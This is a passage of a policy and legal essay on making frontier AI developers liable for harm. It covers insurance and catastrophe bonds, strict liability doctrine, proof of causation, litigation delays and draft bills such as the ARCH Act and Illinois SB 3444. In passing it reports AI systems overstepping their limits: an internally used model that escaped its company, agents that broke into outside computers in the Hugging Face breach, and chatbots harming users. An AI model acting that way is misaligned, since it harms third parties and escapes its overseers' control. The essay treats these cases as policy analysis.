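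Those exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, and they may clarify who bears the risk. But they suggest what could happen if a law required insurance before a model could be deployed. A refusal might mean that the model was dangerous, or only that the insurer disliked uncertainty. If every insurer refused, the requirement would ban safe and dangerous models alike, and legislators would face strong pressure to waive it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism, large building projects stalled, and the government had to intervene.

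Weil has since co-written *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), which accepts that the market can't currently insure extreme AI catastrophes and recommends catastrophe bonds as another source of money. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and receive a high annual return, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. Each developer's payments would depend partly on an independent safety index, based on audits and dangerous capability evaluations. The bonds would therefore also need mandatory tests, with investors rather than an insurer relying on the results.

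Reti and Weil estimate that investors would want a return of 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million, the fund would hold roughly $350 million to $500 million, at most a twentieth of the cost of a $10 billion disaster. The incentive to test would also be small, because even a perfect safety score could not save a developer more than its $10 million payment. That might justify running a $5 million test, but not buying a $40 million package.

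Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off, even when AI companies can get insurance. Many injured people already have health insurance. If AI companies must insure against the same injuries, their customers pay for the extra cover through higher prices. Suppose that each year strict liability would prevent $1 million of injuries among a chatbot's users but add $3 million to the total cost of insuring them. The chatbot would be safer, but its users would be $2 million a year worse off.

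This is a serious objection to a general rule of strict liability for AI, especially for common injuries that people can easily insure themselves against. It matters less for catastrophes, because removing even a small chance of mass deaths could be worth far more than the added cost of insurance.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout proposes that the government insure risks that no market will cover. Governments already do this in part when they help the victims of major disasters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a layered scheme like the one the Price-Anderson Act created for nuclear accidents, and notes that the Act has earned the government a modest amount overall. A government that promises help in advance can demand fees or safety measures in return.

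The fees are difficult to set. In the nuclear scheme, the government charged each plant a fixed amount per unit of power, so an owner could pay less by building a smaller reactor but not by running it more safely. Trout wants fees that reflect the risk. Every developer training a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run. Officials would estimate the damage from various disasters, and experts would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1%, the fee would be $1 billion.

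The experts would include the developers, who know the most about their models but would gain by understating the risk. Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an estimate and also predicts how the others will answer, and an answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose the experts predict that 10% of them will put the risk above some level, but 25% do. In the method's standard form, each of the 25% scores ln(25/10), or about 0.92, while the rest score ln(75/90), or about −0.18. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so each expert should expect an honest answer to score best, provided most others are honest too.

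Trout would also include far more independent experts than developers, ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee, and fine anyone who colluded. He acknowledges the method needs more testing in practice.

The fees would help pay for safety research, which companies underfund because rivals can copy the results. Under a matching rule called quadratic financing, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If five developers each gave $1 million, the government would add $20 million, bringing the total to $25 million. If one developer gave the whole $5 million, the government would add nothing. The rule therefore favours research that several companies find useful.

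Because developers would pay before training, the scheme could charge them for the risk of disasters that would leave nobody to sue, and it would not depend on a near miss happening first. But Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, and his sample survey question asks about models of a given size, not about a particular developer's precautions. A developer that tested thoroughly would then pay the same as a careless rival with a model of the same size, much as nuclear plants did. He mentions individual fees, which could avoid this if the experts knew enough about each company. Weil doubts that anyone can yet assess a model's risk that well in advance, and says that if they could, the government might simply decide whether to allow the model.

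The experts would also need evidence. Larger rewards for informative answers might encourage some to run tests, but most would be outsiders without access to unreleased models. Their estimates, and therefore the fees, would be more accurate if developers had to test their models and share the results.

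## Whether courts would impose strict liability, and how fast

Strict liability gives developers a reason to test, and insurers a reason to check on them, only if developers would owe damages even when they are not at fault. American law has not settled whether they would. Unless a legislature decides, judges will have to determine, state by state, whether building or releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity.

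### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

Judges usually start from the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises the case law. A Restatement does not bind a court until that court adopts it, and states follow different editions. Under both editions in use, the judge, not the jury, decides whether an activity qualifies for strict liability.

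Under the Second Restatement (1977), the judge weighs six factors together: the likelihood of harm to people or property, how serious that harm would be, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. Under the Third Restatement (2010), the claimant must show both that the activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it is not in common use.

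The table applies the six factors to the three things a frontier developer does with a model.

| Factor | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | Low unless the model escapes or someone steals it | Higher if agents can reach outside systems | Depends on the model's abilities and safeguards |
| Seriousness of harm | Potentially very great | Potentially very great | Potentially very great |
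| Whether care removes the risk | Isolation and security remove much of it | Disputed, because agents behave unpredictably | Disputed, because users find ways round safeguards |
| How common it is | A handful of companies | A handful of companies, for the strongest models | Millions of people use the products |
| Fit with the place | Hardly matters | Hardly matters | Hardly matters |
| Value against danger | Value comes later, through use | Mostly faster research | Large and widely shared |

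Training and internal use fit the legal test better than release does, because few companies do either and the developer itself carries on the activity, as a blaster does. Ramakrishnan notes that developers use their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up AI research, and that one such model has already escaped and caused trouble outside the company. Strict liability could be most useful against these dangers, which many testing rules address poorly because a capability test just before public release would come too late.

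### The case for strict liability

Weil thinks strict liability should cover frontier AI development, as it does blasting and keeping tigers. He accepts that applying the rule to software would extend existing law significantly, but says the extension fits the rule's purpose. Care alone does not make a model safe if it might cause mass deaths and nobody knows how to rule that out.

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, compares AI with early nuclear power, whose creators admitted that they did not fully understand the harm it could do. She applies the six factors to a hospital tool that favoured White patients over Black ones when predicting who needed extra care, and concludes that the tool arguably satisfies them. But she proposes dropping two of the factors, common use and fit with the place, and giving more weight to harms that nobody can foresee. Those changes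 suggest that the current test suits AI poorly.

Her emphasis on unforeseeable harm could also hurt a claimant in a state that follows the Third Restatement, which requires a foreseeable risk. A claimant there would do better to show foreseeability by quoting the developers' own warnings about catastrophe. In November 2026, Desai's *‘Strict liability’* revived the comparison with explosives, arguing that the rule would move risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit.

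Kevin Frazier, whom Weil was answering in 2025, argued that norms for AI are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law. Strict liability would avoid this objection because courts applying it would not need such norms.

### Why judges may refuse

Courts have generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous things rather than use them. Ramakrishnan cites *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a case against a gun maker in which an Oregon court required the danger to be "inherent in the activity itself" rather than the result of improper use. A developer that publishes its model's weights looks much like the gun maker, but one that runs the model on its own servers looks less like it, because it takes part in every use and can cut off a customer. Comparing developers to sellers therefore gives the most protection to those that publish weights, which is the riskier form of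 release.

The Third Restatement also makes misuse claims harder to win. A risk counts towards strict liability only if it remains when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and a person who builds a bioweapon is not doing so. A claimant could argue that "everyone" should mean everyone on the developer's side, but the wording favours the developer. The rule fits much better when the harm comes from a model acting on its own.

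Common use may also defeat a strict liability claim. Ramakrishnan points out that it is only one factor in the Second Restatement but an absolute bar in the Third, and he expects dangerous abilities to spread. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that open-source Chinese models would match the company's new hacking abilities within 18 months. But courts treat blasting as uncommon even though many companies do it, because most people never do. Having twenty developers train frontier models instead of five would not obviously make that activity common.

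The developers have a better argument in how widely AI products are used. The Third Restatement's commentary treats electric wires and gas mains as in common use, even where a single company runs them, because they reach most buildings. A judge could see chatbots the same way. Much would depend on whether the judge defined the activity as "providing AI" or as "training models that can attack a power grid".

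Judges also prefer negligence when care would have prevented the accident. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the chemical's maker strictly liable for shipping it, because careful maintenance and handling could have stopped the leak. OpenAI could make the same argument about the Hugging Face breach if better isolation would have contained its agents, but doing so would help prove that it was negligent. If it argued instead that no reasonable precaution would have worked, it would strengthen the case for strict liability. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

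Ryan Calo told Axios in 2026 that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without it, claimants would have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. *Just Strict Liability* criticises the reasoning that makes this outcome likely. It argues that judges who treat strict liability as a policy tool can classify any activity they favour as ordinarily dangerous, and that the more lenient negligence rule then subsidises that activity. This is an argument about what judges should do, so it doesn't count against Calo's forecast.

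Ramakrishnan would object even if the law posed no obstacle. Suppose one model can attack a power grid by itself, another can find flaws in sophisticated code, and a third can find them only in simple code. He thinks a court could decide which ability is "abnormally dangerous" only by weighing the likely harm against the reasons for release, which courts already do in negligence cases. He adds that even releasing a model with strong hacking abilities might be justified if it helped defenders more than attackers. Legislators could still draw a rough line, as they do with speed limits, but judges deciding one case at a time would find that harder.

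### A rule for malfunctions

Ramakrishnan proposes a rule, stricter than ordinary negligence but short of strict liability, for models that behave egregiously. Suppose a chatbot urges a user to kill himself, or an agent steals money that nobody asked it to take. The claimant would not need expert evidence that the developer was careless, because the malfunction alone would be enough to take the case to a jury, which could infer negligence from it. A judge could go further and require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

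The idea extends an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that does not normally happen without it. Many states already have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gave Axios the example of a driverless car that runs a red light. A court could infer fault from the event without examining the software.

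Judges would need to define "malfunction". Ramakrishnan suggests behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate tort if a person did it, or behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or outsiders. Both definitions cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers, but neither clearly covers a model that answers questions from a biologist who uses the answers to commit murder, since the model has worked as intended. The rule would therefore help least with the kind of misuse that many dangerous capability tests are designed to assess.

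For malfunctions, though, it could give developers a better reason to test than strict liability would, because a good test record would be their best defence. In one version of the earlier testing example, under negligence, the developer would test only if courts would find the failure to test careless at least five times out of six. A developer that had to explain a malfunction without test results would probably lose that often.

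Strict liability would not help claimants whose losses tort law does not cover. If an agent repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, and the company spends heavily on investigating, Ramakrishnan thinks the company has no remedy under current tort law. He wants courts to borrow from criminal law and recognise a duty to prevent such behaviour. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who committed fraud. Unless courts take a similar step for AI, near misses like the Hugging Face breach may produce few tort claims, even under strict liability.

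### What courts have decided so far

The leading American ruling came in a products liability case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and held that the chatbot was a product, but did not decide whether it was defective or had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided those questions either.

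Other courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan reports that a Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, and that a federal court in California did the same for some features of social media platforms in 2023. Also in 2023, a California state court held that social media platforms were not products, though it let negligence claims proceed.

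Even if every court followed *Garcia*, products liability would apply only to products that a company sells or distributes. As Ramakrishnan explains, it would not cover a model stolen from a developer's servers, or one that escaped during internal use. Negligence law can cover such cases. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court recognised that a laboratory holding anthrax owes a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. A judge could easily apply that reasoning to stolen model weights.

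*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false information in its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own words and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. That reasoning would apply more readily to other harmful statements than to an attack in which a criminal used a model as one of several tools.

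American courts spent much of late 2026 on procedure. A federal judge in California declined to pause or transfer a proposed class action over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. California has combined many of the private suits against OpenAI into one proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix count nine states whose attorneys general have sued the company, and courts in those states will consider similar claims in parallel. Iowa's suit includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, so it may produce an early ruling on testing. On 1 December, KQED reported that the families in San Francisco were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

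None of these American rulings applies the test for abnormally dangerous activities. A developer deciding today how much to spend on safety would have to guess how courts in fifty states will rule on strict liability.

### Proving that the model caused the harm

Even under strict liability, a claimant must show that the model caused the injury. For a criminal attack, the claimant must normally show that the attack would probably not have succeeded without the model.

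Suppose would-be attackers have a 4% chance of making a pathogen without the model and a 6% chance with it. Of every 100 who use the model, six succeed, and four of those would have succeeded anyway. The model made the difference in a third of the successful attacks, so no victim can show that it probably did in their case. If each attack costs $10 billion, the model adds $200 million of expected harm per attacker, and the developer pays for none of it. Victims could win on statistics alone only if the model more than doubled the chance of success.

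The best evidence of that ratio is a trial that compares novices with and without the model. Courts would therefore want the result of a dangerous capability test, which the developer may never have run without a mandate. A regulator could also act on a lower ratio. A 50% increase in attackers' chances of success would be a good reason to require safeguards, but it would not be enough to win a lawsuit.

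Strict liability is also harder to impose when an attacker causes the harm deliberately. Under the Second Restatement, strict liability for a dangerous activity covers harm that a third person causes innocently, negligently or recklessly, but deliberate acts are not listed. Negligence law is clearer that a third person's crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because such a crime was likely.

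Strict liability might also lead judges to dismiss more cases for weak proof of causation, Ramakrishnan speculates, because they would not hear about misconduct. As an example of a court that did hear about it, Ramakrishnan describes *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a sailor who had gone overboard. The crew had last seen the sailor more than five hours before they noticed he was missing, and nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court required full damages.

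Changes to a model after release make responsibility harder to assign. In one of his examples, a university harms a patient by carelessly adapting a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would make the original developer pay unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. Courts have similarly protected makers of sound components that other companies put into defective machines. But a developer that publishes a model's weights knows that strangers will try to remove the safeguards. If they succeed, a court could reasonably treat the removal as a danger of publishing the weights.

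Several parties may also contribute to one injury. Axios lists the model's maker, the cloud provider, the business that customised the model and the user who gave it a task. If an attack needed help from three models, each was a necessary cause. If any one of the three could have provided all the help, each developer can argue that the attacker would have used a rival's model instead, and under the ordinary rule none of them caused the harm.

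Courts have sometimes changed the rule when it would leave a whole group of victims with nothing. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. California's highest court let them recover from each major manufacturer according to its share of the market. DES was much the same whoever made it, but AI models differ greatly in what they will do. If two developers had 60% and 40% of the market and an attack cost $10 billion, the smaller would owe $4 billion even if its safeguards would have stopped the attacker, so it would get little credit for having built them.

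Class actions and suits by attorneys general exist partly to address harm spread too thinly for anyone to sue alone, such as an AI-assisted fraud that takes $50 from each of a million people. They work only when someone discovers what the losses have in common.

### How long large cases take

The grounding of the Exxon Valdez in March 1989 led to nearly two decades of litigation. In 1994 a jury in Alaska awarded $287 million in compensation to commercial fishermen and $5 billion in punitive damages. On appeal, a federal court cut the punitive damages to $2.5 billion in 2006. In June 2008, in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, the US Supreme Court reduced them to about $507 million.

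| Case | Harm | First major step | Main resolution | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez | March 1989 | Jury verdict, 1994 | Supreme Court ruling, June 2008 | 19 years |
| Deepwater Horizon | April 2010 | BP announces a $20 billion fund, June 2010 | Court approves settlement with governments, April 2016 | 6 years |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | February 2024 | Judge refuses to dismiss, May 2025 | Agreement to settle, January 2026 | Nearly 2 years |

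Exxon paid $303 million in voluntary settlements, and the long litigation was mainly over punitive damages. That is a problem for Weil's near-miss scheme, which relies on punitive awards far larger than the compensation. BP's case went faster partly because the Oil Pollution Act, passed after the Exxon spill, made companies liable without proof of fault and required them to set up a claims process.

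AI developers replace their models much faster than courts resolve cases. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a powerful new model in April 2026 and released Claude Fable 5 in June. A developer that releases a major model every six months would release 38 in the time the Exxon case took and 12 in the time BP's took. Even in *Garcia*, it would have released two or three before the judge's first important ruling. By the time a court explained what was wrong with a model, few people might still be using it.

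Delay also reduces the present value of damages. The $40 million package of tests and safeguards would save a developer $60 million in expected damages if the developer had to pay immediately after a disaster. If the developer discounts future payments at 8% a year, a six-year wait reduces the saving to about $38 million, which is less than the package costs, so the developer no longer buys it. A 19-year wait reduces the saving to $14 million. The $5 million test in the earlier example would still be worth running with a six-year wait, but not with a 19-year one.

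Courts can reduce this effect by adding interest. At 3% a year, the package would be worth about $45 million after six years, so the developer would buy it, but only about $24 million after 19 years. The advantage of delay would disappear completely only if the interest rate matched what the developer could earn on the money.

Ramakrishnan warns that a developer may gamble on a risky product while it waits for a ruinous judgment, so a long case also endangers people outside it.

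### Whether the threat works before a judgment

Weil's theory explains why strict liability can deter developers even if courts are slow. Deterrence comes from what developers expect to pay, so a company can take more care today because of a judgment that may come in ten years, or never. Legislatures can also announce the rule before anyone is hurt. Courts generally apply new common-law rules to the case before them, so a developer cannot assume that the old rule will protect it from liability for a model it releases now.

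BP's experience partly supports him. Its share price fell by more than half in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, long before any trial, so investors responded to expected liability. But BP had known for twenty years that it would be strictly liable for a spill, and the disaster still happened. Nobody can tell how many other disasters the threat of liability prevented.

The reply holds for AI only if developers believe the rule will apply to them. If the $40 million package were so new that negligence liability gave developers no reason to buy it, a developer would do so only if it saw at least a two-thirds chance of a court imposing strict liability, even assuming immediate payment and certain proof. Calo's forecast suggests a much lower chance.

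A clear statute could remove most of the doubt about whether courts would impose strict liability. Doubts about causation, delay and whether the developer could pay would remain unless the statute dealt with those separately. For liability to influence the release date, the people choosing it must also care about a payment that may fall due after they have left the company.

A testing mandate also depends on expectations, since a developer may break a rule it thinks nobody will enforce. But an official can discover a missing test within weeks and act before anyone is hurt, while a court would rule on liability for a catastrophe only after it had happened.

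### Developers and victims in different countries

Foreign victims already sue American developers where the developers are based. The Habib family from Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son died after conversations with ChatGPT, is part of the litigation in San Francisco, KQED reports. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy have also sued in California, alleging that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

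These families do not need to enforce a judgment abroad, because OpenAI's assets are in the United States. OpenAI may argue that another country's courts would be more suitable. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, an American judge sent the victims' claims back to India, where the government settled them for $470 million in 1989. OpenAI would find that argument harder to make about decisions its staff made in San Francisco.

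American victims of a foreign developer would have a harder time recovering damages. An American court might lack authority over a company that merely posted a model's weights online. Victims who won in court would still need to find assets to collect. No treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce American judgments, though they have occasionally done so. Some countries will enforce compensatory damages but not punitive ones. In 1992 Germany's highest civil court enforced the compensatory part of a Californian judgment but refused to enforce the punitive part. Near-miss damages would be especially hard to collect abroad because they are punitive.

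The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive partly solves this problem by letting people injured by a product from a manufacturer outside the EU claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. This helps when a business brings the model to Europe, but does little about a model that anyone can download. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

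Testing rules are also harder to enforce against foreign developers. A government can bar its agencies from using an untested foreign model and order companies not to sell it, which gives developers that want customers in that country a reason to comply. But it cannot easily stop people from downloading the weights. If a foreign developer has no assets or sales in the country where its model does harm, that country's courts and regulators have little power over it.

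## How draft laws combine liability with testing

A legislature can require developers to test their models and also make them pay for harm their models cause. Several draft laws combine the two duties to some degree, and whether the duties reinforce or undermine each other depends on how the laws are worded.

### Why the two can work better together

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) assumed that companies differ in how much harm they could do. Each company knows its own risk but the regulator does not, so the regulator must set one rule for all of them. Liability lets each company match its care to its risk, but it deters too little because some injurers are never sued or cannot pay in full. Shavell found that combining liability with regulation is often better than using either alone.

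The earlier package of tests and safeguards costs $40 million and cuts the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.4%. A second round costs another $30 million and cuts the chance to 0.2%. Suppose one developer could cause $10 billion of harm but has only $4 billion, while another could cause $30 billion of harm and can pay for it. The regulator can't tell which is which.

| Policy | Poorer developer buys | Richer developer buys | Total cost of care and expected harm |
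|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | Nothing | Package and second round | $230 million |
| Package required, no liability | Package | Package | $240 million |
| Both required, no liability | Package and second round | Package and second round | $220 million |
| Package required, with strict liability | Package | Package and second round | $210 million |

Without liability, the regulator's best option is to require the second round of tests from both developers, even though it is worth its cost only for the more dangerous model. With liability, the regulator can require only the basic package of tests, because the richer developer will add the second round anyway. Shavell shows more generally that the best safety rule is less demanding when liability also applies. A testing law combined with liability could therefore require basic tests and let developers decide whether to run the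 costlier ones.

In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson (1990) examined when safety rules and negligence liability are substitutes and when they are complements. They studied companies that can't predict how much care a court will demand. Some take too much care because a little extra spending greatly improves their chance of winning in court, and a minimum safety rule doesn't correct that. Others take too little because they think a court may excuse them. A safety rule complements liability for these companies by raising their care to at least the minimum.

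For example, a developer with $10 billion might think there is only a 30% chance that a court would find it negligent for skipping the package. Skipping it would then cost $30 million in expected damages, less than the package costs, so the developer would skip it unless a rule required it. Strict liability removes the doubt about how much care is enough. Doubt about whether victims can prove their case lowers expected damages in much the same way.

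In both models, a company that obeys the safety rule can still be liable. Draft AI laws differ on whether to allow this. Two hypothetical cases help compare the drafts. In one, a developer's AI agent breaks into the computers of an outside company, which spends $5 million on investigation and repairs. In the other, a criminal uses a model's help to make a pathogen that kills 200 people. At $10 million per life, those deaths cost $2 billion.

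### Strict liability with no credit for testing

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful AI, has written a model bill for state legislatures that relies on strict liability. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to decide whether they are. A developer would be liable for catastrophic harm no matter how careful it had been, and could not defend itself by arguing that the AI model acted autonomously.

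The Act defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or build up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. If families could prove that one company's chatbots had caused 100 separate deaths in a year, the Act would apply to those deaths. Below the thresholds, victims would have only the claims they have now.

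The bill makes all frontier developers that contributed to a model jointly and severally liable, so victims can collect the full amount from any one of them. That company then has to recover the others' shares. If two developers contributed to the model in the pathogen case and one went bankrupt, the other would owe the whole $2 billion. This reduces the judgment-proof problem when at least one developer is rich.

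The Act counts only companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations as frontier developers. A start-up that removed a model's safeguards would therefore owe nothing under it, though victims could still sue the start-up for negligence. The original developer might have to pay all the damages, which would give it a strong reason to check whom it licenses models to.

Parent companies are liable if they have day-to-day authority over how the developer builds, evaluates or releases models. Alphabet could reduce its exposure by leaving those decisions to Google DeepMind, although it might be safer if Alphabet took an interest in them. Passive investors and ordinary board members are exempt. Read literally, the clause could make a chief executive who runs model releases personally liable.

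For models with published weights, the bill makes the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the following five years, including those caused by modified versions. A time limit makes the risk easier to insure, but criminals could still use the model after it expires. The general rule for other models has no time limit and does not require the harm to be foreseeable. If a court treated the clause on published weights as replacing the general rule, developers would face more lenient liability for the riskier form of release.

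The ARCH Act doesn't require testing, and a good test record is no defence. It also doesn't require insurance or charge developers for near misses, so a developer with $500 million would have only a quarter of the proper financial incentive to prevent a $2 billion disaster. State attorneys general could also seek civil penalties, but the bill caps these at $5 million per violation for mass deaths.

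The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defends the bill by arguing that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside a few companies' labs. Under the bill, victims wouldn't have to prove either, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. They would therefore still lose in the earlier example, where the model raised attackers' chance of making a pathogen only from 4% to 6%.

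The bill also voids contracts that make a customer cover the developer's liability. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) recommended letting AI companies and their customers divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who have no contract with the developer. Voiding these contracts stops a rich developer from shifting liability to a small customer that can't pay, but it also stops a developer from shifting liability to a large laboratory that can check its own staff much more easily than the developer can.

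### Testing in exchange for a liability shield

Senate Bill 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), uses similar thresholds for the opposite purpose and would exempt developers that met certain conditions from liability for "critical harms". These are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

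To qualify for the Illinois bill's liability shield, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

The shield blocks negligence claims as well as strict liability claims. A careless developer could therefore owe nothing if its model contributed to 200 deaths, but owe damages for every death if the model contributed to only ten.

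The conditions for the shield require little testing. The protocol must summarise whatever testing procedures the developer uses and state "whether and how" outsiders will assess the model, so a developer could qualify with weak tests and no outside assessment. The developer has to follow the protocol only until release. If it later ignored its own plan for monitoring misuse, it would keep the shield unless its conduct was reckless.

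A developer can also skip the protocol and report for a new model if it doesn't reasonably foresee that the model's abilities or risks will differ materially from those of a model it has already evaluated. A developer that hasn't looked for differences may be less likely to foresee them. If a test did reveal a serious danger, victims could use it to help show that releasing the model was reckless, which would remove the shield. The bill therefore gives developers a reason to run tests that look respectable but reveal no serious dangers.

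A developer with a suitable protocol can also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice, or by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency study its models and release information about the evaluations. The agreement with the agency could lead to good independent tests. But the bill would not require the agency to finish a test before the developer releases the model, or require the developer to act on the result.

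How well a liability shield encourages safety depends on what a developer must do to qualify. A developer that faces a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and could pay the damages, would save $100 million in expected damages by qualifying. If it could qualify by publishing documents that cost $1 million to prepare, it would publish them and decline the $40 million package, which would no longer save it any damages. If qualifying required the package, the developer would buy it but then have no financial reason to reduce the remaining 0.4% risk, just as under a negligence rule that accepts the package as reasonable care.

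Weil and Arnold object to this kind of limit. They want developers to ask what would make their systems safe, "not just what boxes they have to check", and to pay for a catastrophe even if nobody can prove that their safety plan was inadequate.

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a narrower shield in the RISE Act. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes it as the first stand-alone bill to offer developers a conditional shield in return for disclosing how they train and specify their models. The shield covers errors made when professionals such as doctors use AI in their work. The text on congress.wiki preserves state claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The case for excusing the developer is stronger here than when a pathogen kills strangers, because a doctor can check an AI system's advice before acting on it.

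Illinois did not pass SB 3444 in its spring session. On 22 May the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). That summer the state enacted a different bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

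SB 315 also requires yearly outside audits starting in 2028, the first such requirement in the country according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. State officials enforce the law, and it gives victims no new right to sue. But an audit report could help a victim who sues under existing law show what a developer knew.

### Making it costly not to test

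A law can also make developers that don't test worse off in court. Ramakrishnan, for example, proposes charging extra damages to developers that fail to investigate or to hire outside evaluators. In the earlier example, a developer that tested expected to pay $34 million, while one that didn't test expected to pay only $20 million if victims had a 20% chance of proving their case without a test record.

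Doubling damages only for developers that skipped testing would raise that $20 million to $40 million, so the developer would test. If victims had only a 10% chance, the law would have to multiply damages by more than 3.4. The penalty also deters only developers that can pay it. The disaster in that example costs $10 billion, so a developer with $10 billion would lose everything with or without the doubling.

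A harsher version would make directors personally liable if the company released a model without an outside evaluation. Suppose a director has $50 million, the chance of a disaster is 1%, and victims could prove their case 20% of the time. The director's expected loss is $100,000. That is tiny compared with the harm, but because the company pays for the test, a director who owned 1% of it would bear only $50,000 of a $5 million evaluation and would gain by insisting on one. The incentive would remain even if the director expected to leave before any disaster, as long as they stayed liable after leaving. It would mostly disappear if the company could insure its directors against the loss.

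Personal liability could also make directors too cautious, or discourage knowledgeable people from joining the board of an AI company. Directors could protect themselves by hiring the most lenient evaluator, unless the law set standards for evaluators.

The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, deals with testing more directly than the ARCH Act does. It treats frontier models as products. When a court decides whether a model was defective, it must consider whether the developer's testing before deployment was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. The bill lists tests for the ability to cause mass harm, attempts to remove the model's safeguards, and new tests after a significant upgrade. Following a regulation or industry standard is not a complete defence.

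Developers would also have to keep their test results, and their reasons for releasing a model despite known risks, for six years. If a developer could not produce them, a court could assume that the missing records would have counted against it. This gives developers less reason to stay ignorant of a model's risks, but the assumption applies only to the factors that show a defect, so it would not help victims prove that the model caused their injuries. A developer that stays ignorant mainly to make causation harder to prove would keep much of that advantage.

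The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal products liability claim for AI. Developers would have to take reasonable care in designing their systems, and the bill defines design to include testing and auditing, so a claimant could argue that poor testing was itself careless. For most design claims, the claimant would also have to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. A court could infer a defect without this evidence if the accident was of a type that defects ordinarily cause.

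The AI LEAD Act also makes developers strictly liable for defective products, but the victim must still prove that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. If the victim proves this, careful testing would not excuse the developer.

The bill treats a product that breaks an applicable safety rule as defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. Following the rule counts in a product's favor, but a court can still find the product defective. If Congress also passed a testing mandate, a developer that skipped a required test could be much easier to sue, while one that passed would remain liable for dangers the test had missed. This is close to the combination in Shavell's model.

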